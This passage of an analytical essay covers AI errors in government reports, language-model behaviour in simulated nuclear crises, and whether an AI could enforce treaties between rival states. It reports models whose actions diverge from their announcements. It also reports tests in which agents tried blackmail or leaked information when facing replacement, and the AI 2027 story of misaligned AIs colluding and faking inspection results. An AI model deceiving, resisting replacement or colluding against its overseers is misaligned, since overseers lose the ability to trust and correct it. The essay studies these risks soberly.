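Even if the advisers use the shared model for only one question in ten, the majority is wrong about twice as often as before. No individual adviser becomes less accurate, so testing them one at a time would not reveal the problem.

Agreement among advisers also becomes misleading. If five independent advisers give the same answer, the chance that it is wrong is about 1 in 59,000, but if they have all copied the model, the chance is still 1 in 10. In both cases, the minister sees five officials who agree. Marsh worries that apparent consensus in governments may only reflect officials asking chatbots similar questions in similar ways. Because each official sees only her own answer, nobody can detect the problem by reviewing one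 document at a time.

A shared model could still be the better choice if it were much more accurate. One that was wrong only 0.5% of the time would beat the five independent advisers. The comparison also makes human advisers look better than they are, because they read the same newspapers and sometimes fear the same boss, so their mistakes are never fully independent. Nobody seems to have measured how much a shared model increases the number of shared mistakes in a real ministry. A department could test this fairly cheaply by giving the same questions, with known answers, to staff with and without the tool and counting how often several people made the same mistake.

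### Errors that reached the public

Published cases show that mistakes get past reviewers, but the strength of the evidence that AI caused them varies widely. The American tariffs of April 2025 are the most famous case, though the evidence that AI was responsible is among the weakest. The formula divided America's goods trade deficit with a country by American goods imports from that country and halved the result, with a minimum tariff of 10%. A country that sold the United States $100 billion of goods and bought $40 billion would face a tariff of 30%.

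Chatbots gave people much the same formula, but those people asked after the tariff announcement, when they already knew what they were looking for. The government published a version with two extra terms for how imports and prices respond to tariffs, and set them at 4 and 0.25, which cancel out. This suggests that somebody wanted the simple ratio, but it doesn't show where they got it.

Invented references can be a sign that AI was used to prepare a government report. In May 2025 an American presidential commission on children's health published a report that cited several studies that do not exist. The White House blamed "formatting issues". Journalists also found that some web addresses in the report's references contained a tag associated with OpenAI's software. The tag is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT to find or format references, though it doesn't show who wrote the argument.

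Later that year the consulting firm Deloitte had to correct a report for which the Australian government had paid about A$440,000. The report reviewed a computer system that automatically penalises people on welfare who miss their obligations. A university researcher noticed that it cited academic works that did not exist, and it also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. The corrected version disclosed that the firm had used a language model, and Deloitte repaid part of its fee. The government said the recommendations had not changed. That may be true, but it does not resolve the problem with the references, which were supposed to give readers a reason to believe the recommendations.

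A ten-year education plan for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador cited at least 15 sources that journalists could not find. One was a film that a university's citation guide uses as a made-up example. A language model could easily have copied it from there, but so could a careless person, and nobody has proved which happened.

Invented sources are among the easiest AI errors to prove, since anyone can search for the article, although *The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (2026) warns that they can be hard to detect. Errors about simple facts are also easy to prove. Medaglia mentions an AI assistant for the European Parliament's archives that misidentified the first president of the European Commission. Journalists have nothing to search for when a summary leaves out the best option, so the known cases are probably a poor guide to how common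 such omissions are.

None of these reports shows that an AI error changed what a government did. A British police case comes closer. In October 2025 West Midlands Police advised that supporters of the Israeli football club Maccabi Tel Aviv should not attend a match in Birmingham, and a local safety group barred them. The intelligence behind the advice included a report of trouble at a match between Maccabi and West Ham that never took place. The chief constable first told members of parliament that the error came from an internet search, but in January 2026 he corrected himself and said it came from Microsoft Copilot.

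The evidence that the invented match came from AI is very strong, because the official responsible admitted it against his own interest. The evidence that it led to the ban is weaker, because the match was one item among several and the police inspectorate found other errors unrelated to AI. The inspectorate also concluded that confirmation bias had shaped the force's case, as the force had looked for evidence to support the ban it wanted. An officer could have found out in a minute that the match never happened, but would have needed a reason to doubt it.

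## What language models do in simulated crises

Researchers test what a language model would advise in a crisis by inventing one and having the model play a national leader or a leader's adviser. In many of these simulations, models have threatened or used nuclear weapons. But the results depend heavily on how the researchers set up the crisis. GPT-5.2, for example, recommended a nuclear launch in nearly every run of one study and in fewer than 2% of its answers about crises in another.

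### How researchers build a simulated crisis

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera and colleagues, 2024), an early study, uses the usual design of a scenario, a menu of actions, a score and repeated runs. Elbaum and Panter (2025) reused this design, so they describe it in detail in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*.

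The simulation has eight invented countries, each with its own history and goals. Each run opens with a quiet day, an invasion or a cyberattack. One language model plays all eight countries. Each simulated day, it chooses their actions from a list of 27, from opening peace talks to launching a nuclear attack. A language model then summarizes the consequences, and the model playing the countries gets this summary before choosing their next actions. The simulation ends after 14 days.

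Rivera and colleagues measured the results with an escalation score, in which opening peace talks or disarming can score as low as −2 and a nuclear attack scores 60. They chose these values by judgement, and the values give rare events a lot of weight, since one nuclear attack can cancel out 30 peace initiatives. They ran each simulation ten times because a model's answers are partly random.

Researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, in simulated crises. All five escalated early, often suddenly and in no predictable pattern, and none had calmed the situation by the end. The models tended to start arms races, which in rare cases led to nuclear attacks. GPT-4-Base was the most aggressive and the only one trained without reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the developer trains it to give more of the kind they prefer.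 This suggests that RLHF makes models more restrained, though one model trained without it is weak evidence.

Another 2024 study, *Human vs. Machine*, compared language models with people, which most others don't do. Lamparth and colleagues gave the models and national security experts the same invented crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and shifted when details of the scenario changed. Newer models have since replaced the ones in both studies, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

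### A tournament between three newer models

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had more recent models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games. Over 329 turns, the models wrote about 780,000 words of reasoning.

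The two invented states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One has more warheads and better technology, while the other has a much larger army and an unpredictable leader. On each turn, each model assesses the situation, predicts the rival's next move, announces an action and then privately chooses the one it will actually take. The 30 available actions range from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and other cities. Both sides act at the same time, and the one that escalates further gains territory. A lead of five points wins the game outright.

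Payne treats differences between what the models announced and what they did as deception. At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time. At the middle levels, which include nuclear tests, threats and limited strikes, its actions went further than its announcements 70% of the time. But by Payne's description, each side saw the other's announcement only after both had acted. A false announcement could therefore affect a model's reputation, but it could not mislead the rival about the move it accompanied. The games are good evidence that models will announce one thing and do another, but weaker evidence that they can fool an opponent by doing so.

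Payne also built accidents into the games. Any action at the nuclear level, even a warning, had a 5% to 15% chance of escalating by one to three steps, and only the side responsible knew this was unintended. Accidents happened in 18 of the 21 games. The models were prompted to consider telling the rival, but none did, and the rivals took the accidents for deliberate aggression. An adviser that never suggested admitting a mistake would make poor use of the crisis channels governments are setting up.

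#### The effect of a deadline

In nine of the games, the models were told only that play would last at most 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, and the model holding more territory at the deadline won. The deadline almost reversed the models' ranking. The table excludes games in which a model played against itself.

| Model | Games won without a deadline | Games won with a deadline |
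|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 (100%) | 2 of 6 (33%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 (0%) | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 (25%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 was restrained and kept losing ground. The most extreme step it took in a typical game was to move tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapons closer to the front. With a deadline, it typically went as far as threatening the rival's cities. In one game over mineral rights, it was behind on the final turn and reasoned that it had no later chance to recover, so it chose a limited nuclear strike and won. In another, Claude was almost four points ahead with one turn left before the last, and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened Claude's cities and won by a knockout.

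GPT-5.2 played only twelve games, but luck alone is unlikely to explain why it did better with a deadline. If its six wins had fallen at random among those games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3% of the time. Easier opponents alone don't explain the difference either, since it lost all three games against Claude without a deadline and won all three with one.

Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the deadline's effect from that of the scenarios, because the games with a deadline used different scenarios from those without one. The scenarios without a deadline concerned the loyalty of allies or a shift in power between the two states. Those with a deadline included a plot to overthrow the government and a rival apparently about to launch a nuclear attack, and such threats might lead to escalation even with unlimited time. The mineral dispute is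 the best evidence for Payne's interpretation, because it threatened a country's economy and technology but not its existence, and GPT-5.2 still used nuclear weapons, winning both games. Testing the same scenario with and without a deadline would provide much more convincing evidence.

Payne suspects that RLHF trained GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the alternative was certain defeat. He accepts that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this. If he is right, a safety test with no time pressure could greatly understate how likely a model is to escalate in a crisis.

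#### What the 95% counts

The tournament's most quoted result is the 95% of games in which models either threatened to use nuclear weapons or used them, depending on the report. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) reported that the models used nuclear weapons in 95% of games. King's College London's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to threats in its headline but quotes Payne as saying that 95% of games saw "tactical nuclear use".

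The confusion comes from Payne's paper, which gives the same figure for two different things. In 95% of games (20 of 21), both sides at least signaled that they might use nuclear weapons, for example by announcing that they were considering it. Payne also writes that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games, meaning that at least one side reached level 450 on his scale, where limited nuclear strikes begin.

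Both counts can be correct. In the game that GPT-5.2 played against itself without a deadline, neither side went beyond a nuclear signal, so a side could have reached level 450 only in the other 20 games. Counting sides instead of games shows the difference between signals and use more clearly. Of the 42 sides in the tournament, 41 made a nuclear signal and 32 reached level 450 or higher.

But a model can reach level 450 or higher without using a nuclear weapon, because two of the higher steps are threats, one to target the rival's major cities and the other to prepare a final strike. A model that went straight from conventional fighting to threatening cities would be counted as having used nuclear weapons even if it never fired one. Payne mentions three times when a side made such a threat before anyone had used a nuclear weapon. If no strike followed in those games, nuclear weapons would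 have been used in 17 of 21 games, or 81%. Nuclear signals occurred in every game and nuclear strikes in most of them, probably between 81% and 95%.

All-out nuclear war was much rarer. Three sides reached it. Gemini chose it deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident after choosing a less extreme action.

Press coverage misstated another figure. Axios reported that when an enemy used nuclear weapons, opponents backed down 25% of the time. In Payne's paper, the 25% covers every action at the nuclear level, including mere signals. For actions at level 450 or higher, he gives 18% in the main text and 14%, or 4 cases in 28, in an appendix. Whichever figure is right, nuclear escalation rarely made the other model back down.

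### Results that point elsewhere

The largest set of results since Payne's tournament comes from Jensen and colleagues at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, and the company Scale AI. They asked eight models what a country should do in 151 situations involving nuclear weapons. Half were crises or conflicts, in which the model could recommend not escalating, threatening or using conventional force, or threatening or using nuclear force. The other half concerned decisions such as whether to build nuclear weapons or join an arms control agreement. The researchers varied the country and the wording and asked each question five times, collecting about 380,000 answers.

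On the crisis questions, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model. These results fit the idea of a nuclear taboo, a strong norm against using such weapons, better than Payne's results do. But they also suggest that the taboo may not stop models from recommending threats.

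When a model was asked each crisis question five times, it gave the same answer every time for only 43% of the questions. For 24%, it recommended a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and something less extreme in others. Two staff officers who asked the same question a minute apart could get very different recommendations.

Models also recommended a nuclear threat or strike more often when advising North Korea (31% of answers) than when advising the United States (about 10%). In an earlier benchmark by Jensen and others, which Elbaum and Panter describe, models were most aggressive when they played the United States or Britain. That benchmark used older models and covered foreign policy more broadly, so the results do not contradict each other. They show that how hawkish a model seems for a given country can depend on the set of questions.

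#### Calming a model with a sentence

Elbaum and Panter tested whether ordinary users could make a model less aggressive. They repeated the quiet opening of Rivera's simulation with Mistral-7B, a small model with relatively little safety training, which they expected to be hard to restrain. They either lowered its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are, or added fewer than 50 words to its instructions.

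| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.37 | |
| Summary of research on escalation added | not given | 8% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against risks | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature cut from 1 to 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to consider how to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Nuclear attacks were already rare, and none occurred when the models were instructed to consider de-escalation. Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature.

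Their experiment supports a narrower claim, that a simple change in instructions can have a large effect. They tested a single small model, with ten runs for each change, and even the versions that escalated least had escalated somewhat by the final day. They also acknowledge that the score doesn't measure whether a country achieved its goals. A country that surrendered to every threat might score very well. If one added sentence can make a model escalate less, an official who wants a more aggressive recommendation could probably get it by adding a different sentence.

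#### Asking in Japanese

Changing the language of the request can have a similar effect. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to advise a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a contest over a resource. The opponent has no nuclear weapons and cannot retaliate, the country's leaders expect to win, and a nuclear launch wins immediately. The request does not mention civilians or morality. Touchent gave each model the same three situations in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, with 30 runs of each.

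In one situation, the country was already certain to win without a launch. Claude Sonnet 4.6 still recommended launching in 40% of the English runs, but in none of the Japanese or French runs. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended it in 53% of the English runs, 13% of the Japanese runs, and all of the French and Portuguese runs. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, recommended launching in most runs whatever the language.

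The language a model reasons in seems to matter more than the language of the question. Touchent kept the request in English but told Claude which language to write its analysis in. Claude launched in 93% of runs when it had to reason in English and in 37% when it had to reason in Japanese. The request was the same in both cases, so a poor translation of it cannot explain the difference. The rate had been 40% before Touchent added the instruction to reason in English, which suggests that telling a model to think a problem through does not necessarily make it more careful.

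In Japanese, Claude often wrote about moral duty or the loss of millions of lives, although nobody had raised either, and it sometimes did the same in English. In the situation where a launch was unnecessary, Claude launched in 1 of the 13 English runs in which it used moral language and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent cautions that this does not prove the moral language caused the restraint, because the model produced the reasoning and the decision together.

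All three 2026 studies tested GPT-5.2, so comparing its results shows how much study design matters. The table's tournament figures include both sides of the game the model played against itself.

| Setting | GPT-5.2's task | How often it chose nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Tournament without a deadline | Lead a country for up to 40 turns | Reached level 450 or higher in 1 of 6 cases |
| Tournament with a deadline | Lead a country for 12 to 20 turns | Reached level 450 or higher in 8 of 8 cases |
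| Contest without retaliation | Advise a country whose leaders expect to win | Launched in 93% to 100% of runs |
| Benchmark of crisis questions | Recommend one of five responses | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |

### Whether the game causes the escalation

Some games reward aggressive moves. In Payne's tournament, territory goes to the side that escalates further, so a model that makes concessions usually loses territory. The instructions also encourage escalation. In the scenario about an imminent nuclear attack, the models read that success required "decisive nuclear action".

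One of Payne's most alarming findings is that no model ever chose any of the eight kinds of concession on the menu, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. Payne suggests that training may have made models unable to give in, or that they see any concession as ruinous for their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the simulation's rules, one side's gain is always the other's loss, so the two leaders cannot reach a compromise that leaves both better off. Leaders in a real crisis often can, because both sides would lose from a war.

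Models behaved very differently under the same rules, so the rules only partly explain the results. In the scenario about the loyalty of allies, GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without going beyond a nuclear signal, while a game between Claude and Gemini reached threats against cities. In the scenario about an imminent attack, Gemini chose all-out nuclear war on the fourth turn. In a different game with the same instructions, Claude began by returning its forces to their pre-crisis positions and went on to win. It reasoned that the intelligence was only moderately reliable and that acting on a mistake could start the war it wanted to prevent.

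#### Giving the model a goal

League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the goals researchers set cause much of the escalation in simulated crises. Both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which helps design American nuclear weapons. They had models play two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute. The models described their own moves instead of choosing from a menu, and at first they also set their own goals. In those runs, the models demonstrated nuclear weapons but avoided war. They avoided it again when League and Dawson gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. The models used nuclear weapons only when the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms.

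League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, so they do not claim to have found the cause. The comparison still suggests that free-form moves are not enough to prevent escalation, since the models could also make them in the version that ended in nuclear use. League and Dawson propose a few hundred runs with one model and one scenario, some using a menu and others free-form moves. In each group, the model would set its own goal in half the runs and be given one in the rest.

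Their suspicion, if right, is only partly reassuring. Governments in a crisis usually have goals, and an official asking for advice is likely to mention them. A model that becomes dangerous when told to win a dispute could therefore be dangerous when a government uses it.

#### Choosing from a menu

Menus may also steer a model towards force by leaving out what it would otherwise suggest. Jensen and colleagues checked this by repeating some of their questions with "None of the above" as an extra option. Models chose it in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 28 of 72 answers on other subjects. Two of the researchers then compared the 40 alternatives the models proposed with the original options. In 28 cases, at least one researcher thought the alternative matched what the model had usually chosen from the menu. Of the other 12 alternatives, eight were more restrained or cooperative and four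 were more forceful.

This suggests that menus distort the results somewhat but do not cause the whole problem. The distortion may be greater for questions about cooperation. On arms control, the original menu offered only cooperation or refusal. Models rejected the listed options in 14 of 24 answers, each time proposing to cooperate on certain conditions. Much of diplomacy consists of conditional offers, so a study that leaves them out could make a model look less useful to a negotiator than it is.

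#### Learning from texts about war

Models may also escalate because of the texts they are trained on. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, point out that the classic books on nuclear strategy focus on threats and resolve, while much less has been written about ending a nuclear war or accepting a defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats believable, and their private doubts rarely appear in the training data.

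Touchent's results offer some support for this explanation. Some models were more restrained in Japanese, and Japanese writing about nuclear weapons draws heavily on survivors' experiences. However, Touchent could not inspect the training data, and the models rarely mentioned Hiroshima, so the link remains a guess. Training texts also cannot be the whole explanation, because the models' behaviour changed when one side received a goal, even though the training texts were the same in all three of League and Dawson's versions.

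League and Dawson found a clearer sign of models repeating what they had read. In a set of games about the Napoleonic Wars, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, even when events in the game made this a strange decision. A model that repeats history this way would be least useful in a crisis unlike any before it.

Panda and Reddie also object that games between models reveal little about how human leaders would fight a nuclear war. They are right, but the objection is weaker when the question is how an AI adviser would behave. League and Dawson reply that people and AI systems may increasingly make such decisions together, so both are worth studying.

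#### Running too few games

Payne acknowledges that 21 games are too few to establish all of his findings with confidence. Jensen's benchmark has far more data, but each answer is a single decision, so it cannot show how two sides provoke each other over many turns. More runs also would not correct a model's bias. League and Dawson compare repeated runs of a biased model to weighing the same steak a hundred times on a scale that always reads too heavy, which gives a precise but wrong average.

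### From a simulation to a real leader

These studies can't be used to estimate how often a language model would recommend a nuclear strike to a real president, because the models knew or could easily guess that they were in a game or an exercise. Touchent chose a board game format because several models, especially Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear weapon. Refusing is safer than launching, but it offers limited protection if an official can get around the refusal by calling the question a game.

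A real staff would also probably ask for something other than a decision, such as a summary, a list of options or a prediction of how the rival would respond. People can defer to such advice without noticing that it is slanted. Jensen and colleagues worry that tools which readily suggest nuclear threats could make these threats seem more normal. That could happen even if no model ever recommended a strike.

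The studies are more useful as a guide to testing a particular tool before a crisis. A ministry's version of a model may have its own instructions, documents and software, and Jensen and colleagues warn that it may behave differently from the basic models they tested. For the missing patrol boat, naval staff could ask the tool for its recommendation five times, then swap the two countries, add a deadline, change the stated goal and try another language. If the recommendation changed from a telephone call to an air strike, they would know not to rely on a single answer.

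Some of these changes ought to affect the advice. A real deadline can rule out options that take time, and countries have different policies on nuclear weapons. When the models in Jensen's follow-up check advised China, a quarter of their answers mentioned the country's promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The staff would therefore need specialists to judge which changes in the answers were reasonable.

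Consistent advice could still be bad. Of the eight models in the benchmark, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers about crises, and it also recommended nuclear use most often. Researchers have no real cases to compare such advice with, because no two nuclear powers have ever fought a nuclear war. Jensen and colleagues suggest putting the same questions to human experts, but this would leave some uncertainty, since the experts often disagree and have never had to make the decision either.

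## Whether rival states could trust an AI enforcer

A language model that recommends a nuclear launch when asked in English but restraint when asked in Japanese would be a poor choice to enforce a treaty between nuclear powers. Supporters of AI-enforced agreements have more dependable systems in mind, but even a dependable enforcer would have to satisfy two governments that expect each other to cheat. A government could also have good reasons to refuse an enforcer that worked perfectly.

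### Proving which system is running

Suppose two rival states agree that the AI agents in their cyber forces will obey a treaty banning attacks on power grids. Each must then show the other that its agents are the agreed ones. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine the similar problem of how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They conclude that a rival would have to believe both that the AI systems it knows about are harmless to it and that there are no highly capable systems it doesn't know about.

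Engineers have some good ideas for checking the known systems. A state could share a cryptographic fingerprint of the agreed model, a short string calculated from the billions of numbers that make up the model. Changing any of those numbers would change the string. Security hardware of the kind Aarne and Petrie describe could then report the fingerprint of the model each chip is running. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) lists related methods, including proofs that a particular model produced a particular answer.

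The checks would have to be continuous. Patell and Guest point out that anyone who has a model's weights can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse certain requests. An inspection on the day of signing would therefore reveal little about how the model would behave a week later.

A fingerprint also doesn't show how a model will behave. But a rival can run the same program many times on different inputs before relying on it, an advantage software has over human officials. Hammond and colleagues say that such trial runs can reduce mistrust in theory, but that researchers have yet to study them with agents in real strategic situations. A state could also run exactly the agreed model but give it forged records of an attack, which might lead it to conclude wrongly that the treaty allowed a response.

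Proving that a state has no secret systems is much harder. Patell and Guest think this might require tracking large amounts of computing power throughout a country, which few governments would welcome. *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast published in 2025, compares several ways to do it in an appendix. The easiest agreement to check would be one to switch off all advanced AI chips, since inspectors would only have to confirm that the chips were off. But it would be extremely expensive, and each side would assume the other had hidden some chips.

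According to the appendix, a little cheating might be tolerable for a while. A hidden cluster with 5% of a country's former computing power could do AI research at only about 5% of the former speed, so five years of secret work would produce about three months' worth of progress. Over a longer period, the advantage would go to whichever side was better at smuggling and spying. If both countries instead kept their chips running under supervision, a small secret data centre would struggle to compete with the large ones.

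This reasoning applies to research but not to theft, because running a stolen model takes far less computing power than training it. It also assumes that computing power remains the main limit on progress. Better methods could let a small cluster do much more, which is one reason to restrict research as well as hardware. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would restrict both.

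*AI 2027* also describes a bolder solution, in which the enforcer looks for the secret systems. The two states design a new AI together and gradually replace their old systems with it. If one state breaks the agreement when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight that 30% of its own infrastructure and all of its rival's. Once most of the old systems are gone, hiding a data centre becomes very risky, because the new AI running on the state's own computers is bound to find and expose it.

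The threat would be weak at first, when the new AI controlled only a few chips. In one version of the story in *AI 2027*, the two countries replace their chips on the same schedule so that neither gains by backing out, and a note adds that they could start with the most important chips. *AI 2027* argues that the arrangement would remove the need for trust between the governments, but it would also require both of them to trust the enforcer completely.

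### Whether the enforcer serves both sides

AI systems are not yet trustworthy enough to enforce agreements between rival states. *Treaty-Following AI* notes that even fairly simple AI systems can be unreliable or sycophantic in high-stakes government work such as military planning. It cites tests in which leading AI agents tried blackmail or leaked sensitive information when they faced replacement or a change in their goals, often despite direct orders not to. It also warns that outsiders can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in the material it reads. None of these systems was enforcing a treaty, but an enforcer would need to stay within its authority even when a government tried to replace it.

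*AI 2027* imagines what could happen if states handed enforcement to a far more capable system. The story's two endings split in late 2027, when the leading American company has evidence that its best AI may be deceiving it and a committee has to decide whether to keep using the system.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. The AI builds a successor, Agent-5, that secretly serves it instead of the company. Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior American officials. China's best AI is also misaligned, and the two systems privately agree to support each other against people. Both urge their governments to build new weapons. In 2029, with both countries heavily armed, they propose a peace deal in which a jointly designed AI called Consensus-1 replaces them both. Consensus-1 carries out a compromise between the two AI systems that designed it, although everyone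 believes that it wants America and China to flourish. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to stop and reassess. The company shuts down the suspect AI and develops safer ones, the first of which reason in plain English that people can read. By 2028 its newest model, Safer-4, serves its American masters. China's model, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned, and it secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two systems write a decoy treaty that gives both governments almost everything they want. They again design Consensus-1 to enforce the treaty, but it also enforces the secret deal. Safer-4 tells the White House about both agreements, while DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy. The treaty prevents a war, but around 2030 China's AI systems sabotage the Chinese government's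 attempt to suppress protests, and a bloodless coup removes the government. Other countries then join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

Checking the hardware would not have helped in either ending. Consensus-1 runs on the agreed chips under international monitoring, but the betrayal is built into the design that both governments approved.

The slowdown ending also shows how hard it could be to warn a rival. American diplomats tell China that DeepCent-2 is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine the model. Chinese leaders suspect a trick, so the Americans supply tests that China can run in its own data centres, and older Chinese models build and run them. The results indicate that DeepCent-2 is safe, but it has long managed security at those data centres and could have tampered with the results. In the race ending, Agent-5 builds a fake inspection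 tool that gives accurate results in every trial but falsely reports that the AI's thoughts are harmless.

*AI 2027* is a story, so it can't show how likely the events it describes are. It also assumes AI far more capable than the systems of 2026, and it recommends neither of its endings. It is useful because it shows that a government that relies on its own AI to check the enforcer may have no independent check.

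AI 2027 is fairly optimistic about the enforcer's design. It says nobody could build one today, but if researchers learn to make a superintelligent AI follow its developer's specification, they can also make it follow a treaty. This seems plausible, but both governments would need to know how to do it. In the scenario's slowdown ending, only the American side does, and China loses everything it thought the treaty protected.

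A more modest answer is to give the enforcer less power. The auditor in Forethought's sketch would only write reports, and a treaty-following agent would only refuse some instructions. A misaligned auditor could still start a war by inventing a violation, but it couldn't take control of the country it inspected. Each state could also build its own auditor and call in human inspectors if the auditors disagreed. That would catch many errors, but not if the auditors secretly cooperated, as the two AI systems do in the story.

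### When cheating could win everything

In the example of two states limiting their military AI, keeping the agreement is worth 3 to each, and cheating successfully is worth 5. An enforcer then has to stop just over half of all violations. But a state that broke out of a treaty on powerful AI might gain a lasting advantage over every rival. Suppose this is worth 50. If the enforcer stops a violation with probability p, cheating is worth 1 when it fails and 50 when it succeeds, or on average:

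50 − 49p

This is less than 3 only if p is above 47/49, or about 96%. The governments would also need evidence that the enforcer was that good. They could stage violations and see whether it stopped them all. The last column of the table gives the number it would have to stop in a row for them to be 95% confident that it met the standard.

| Value of cheating successfully | Share of violations the enforcer must stop | Staged violations it must stop without a miss |
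|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 5 |
| 50 | 96% | 72 |
| 500 | 99.6% | 746 |

Even 72 successes would be reassuring only if the staged violations resembled what a hostile state would try, and a government with an unusually good trick would probably save it for a real violation.

With such high stakes, small differences in the share of violations the enforcer stops also matter a great deal. If it stops 95%, a state does better by cheating even when its rival is certain to comply. At 96%, a state should comply if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same, and at 97% that threshold falls to about 5%. A difference of two percentage points could determine whether an enforcer is nearly useless or very good, and the governments would struggle to measure it.

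The enforcer could be less reliable if states were also penalized for cheating. If it stopped only half of all violations, a state caught cheating would have to lose a deposit worth about 15 times as much to it as keeping the agreement. But a penalty that looks large today might be trivial to a country that powerful AI had made much richer and stronger, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem.

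Under one proposal, the United States could keep a large number of its AI chips in another country and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise. This has an advantage over a deposit of money with a fixed return date, since a state could wait to get its money back and then attack. A very powerful state might take the chips back by force, but the host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack elsewhere, so the attacker would have to strike both places at once.

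Other ways of showing good intentions look weaker. A peaceful state might spend heavily on a gesture to reassure its rivals, but an aggressive one would copy it. Patell and Guest argue that the aggressive state would have more reason to pay, because it would gain more if its rivals left it alone until it was ready. Public promises are weak because voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign enemy.

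The figure of 50 may also be too high. Patell and Guest say it is far from clear that AI could give one country a decisive advantage, since the country would also have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. If a successful violation had a one-in-ten chance of being worth 50 and was otherwise worth 1, its average value would be 5.9, and the enforcer would need to stop about 59% of violations. A weaker enforcer might therefore be good enough if AI probably can't overturn the nuclear balance.

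### Threats nobody can withdraw

Technology that makes promises believable can also make threats believable. Hammond and colleagues give the example of ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. Ransomware would be more effective if the criminals could guarantee that payment would restore the files. Similarly, a state could program its weapons to attack unless a rival met a complicated list of demands, and then show that nobody could change the program. Schwartz and Horowitz found that British MPs were more willing to give way to an automated nuclear threat than to one that a leader controlled.

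This could lead to what Hammond and colleagues, borrowing a term from Daniel Kokotajlo, call a "commitment race". As in Schelling's game of chicken, the state that commits first has an advantage, so both have a reason to act before they have thought carefully. Suppose two countries are about to negotiate over fishing near a disputed island. Each secretly programs its navy to use force unless it gets at least 60% of the catch. Either demand might have worked alone, but together they add up to 120%, and neither government can back down. Hammond and colleagues add that a few such commitments could set off others across a network of AI agents. In this example, that might happen if each country had allies that had automated their promises to defend it.

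States could make extortion less attractive by giving in only some of the time. Suppose two countries share a fishing catch worth 10, a fair share is 5, and one country demands 6, threatening to leave both with nothing if the other refuses. If the other country accepts such demands 80% of the time, the first gets 4.8 on average, so it would do better to ask for a fair share. But one time in five, both would suffer the threatened result. That might be acceptable if the threat is a ruined fishing season, but it would be terrible if the threat is nuclear war. The two countries might also honestly disagree about what is fair.

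There is no agreed solution to commitment races. The online essay *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* argued that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would easily solve them, but by 16 April 2025 its author had found "a potentially fatal flaw" in the argument. The author still thought the idea might stop a small overlap between two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

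Hammond and colleagues recommend restricting the areas in which AI systems may make binding commitments and keeping people involved in the most dangerous decisions. They also want researchers to develop agents that can renegotiate a commitment fairly when circumstances change. Reputation may be a safer basis for trust than a binding device. A state can also build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it has to accept the losses from doing so and escape punishment afterwards.

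A simpler safeguard would be for a treaty enforcer to carry out only what both states had signed, so that neither could use it to make its own threats. But a state could still use the same technology to build a second device for making threats, and it could also threaten the other state into signing.

### Promises made under threat

In Berlin in March 1939, Hermann Göring threatened to bomb Prague unless the Czechoslovak president, Emil Hácha, signed a document placing the Czech lands under German protection, and Hácha signed. An AI enforcer that checked only for valid signatures would have enforced the agreement.

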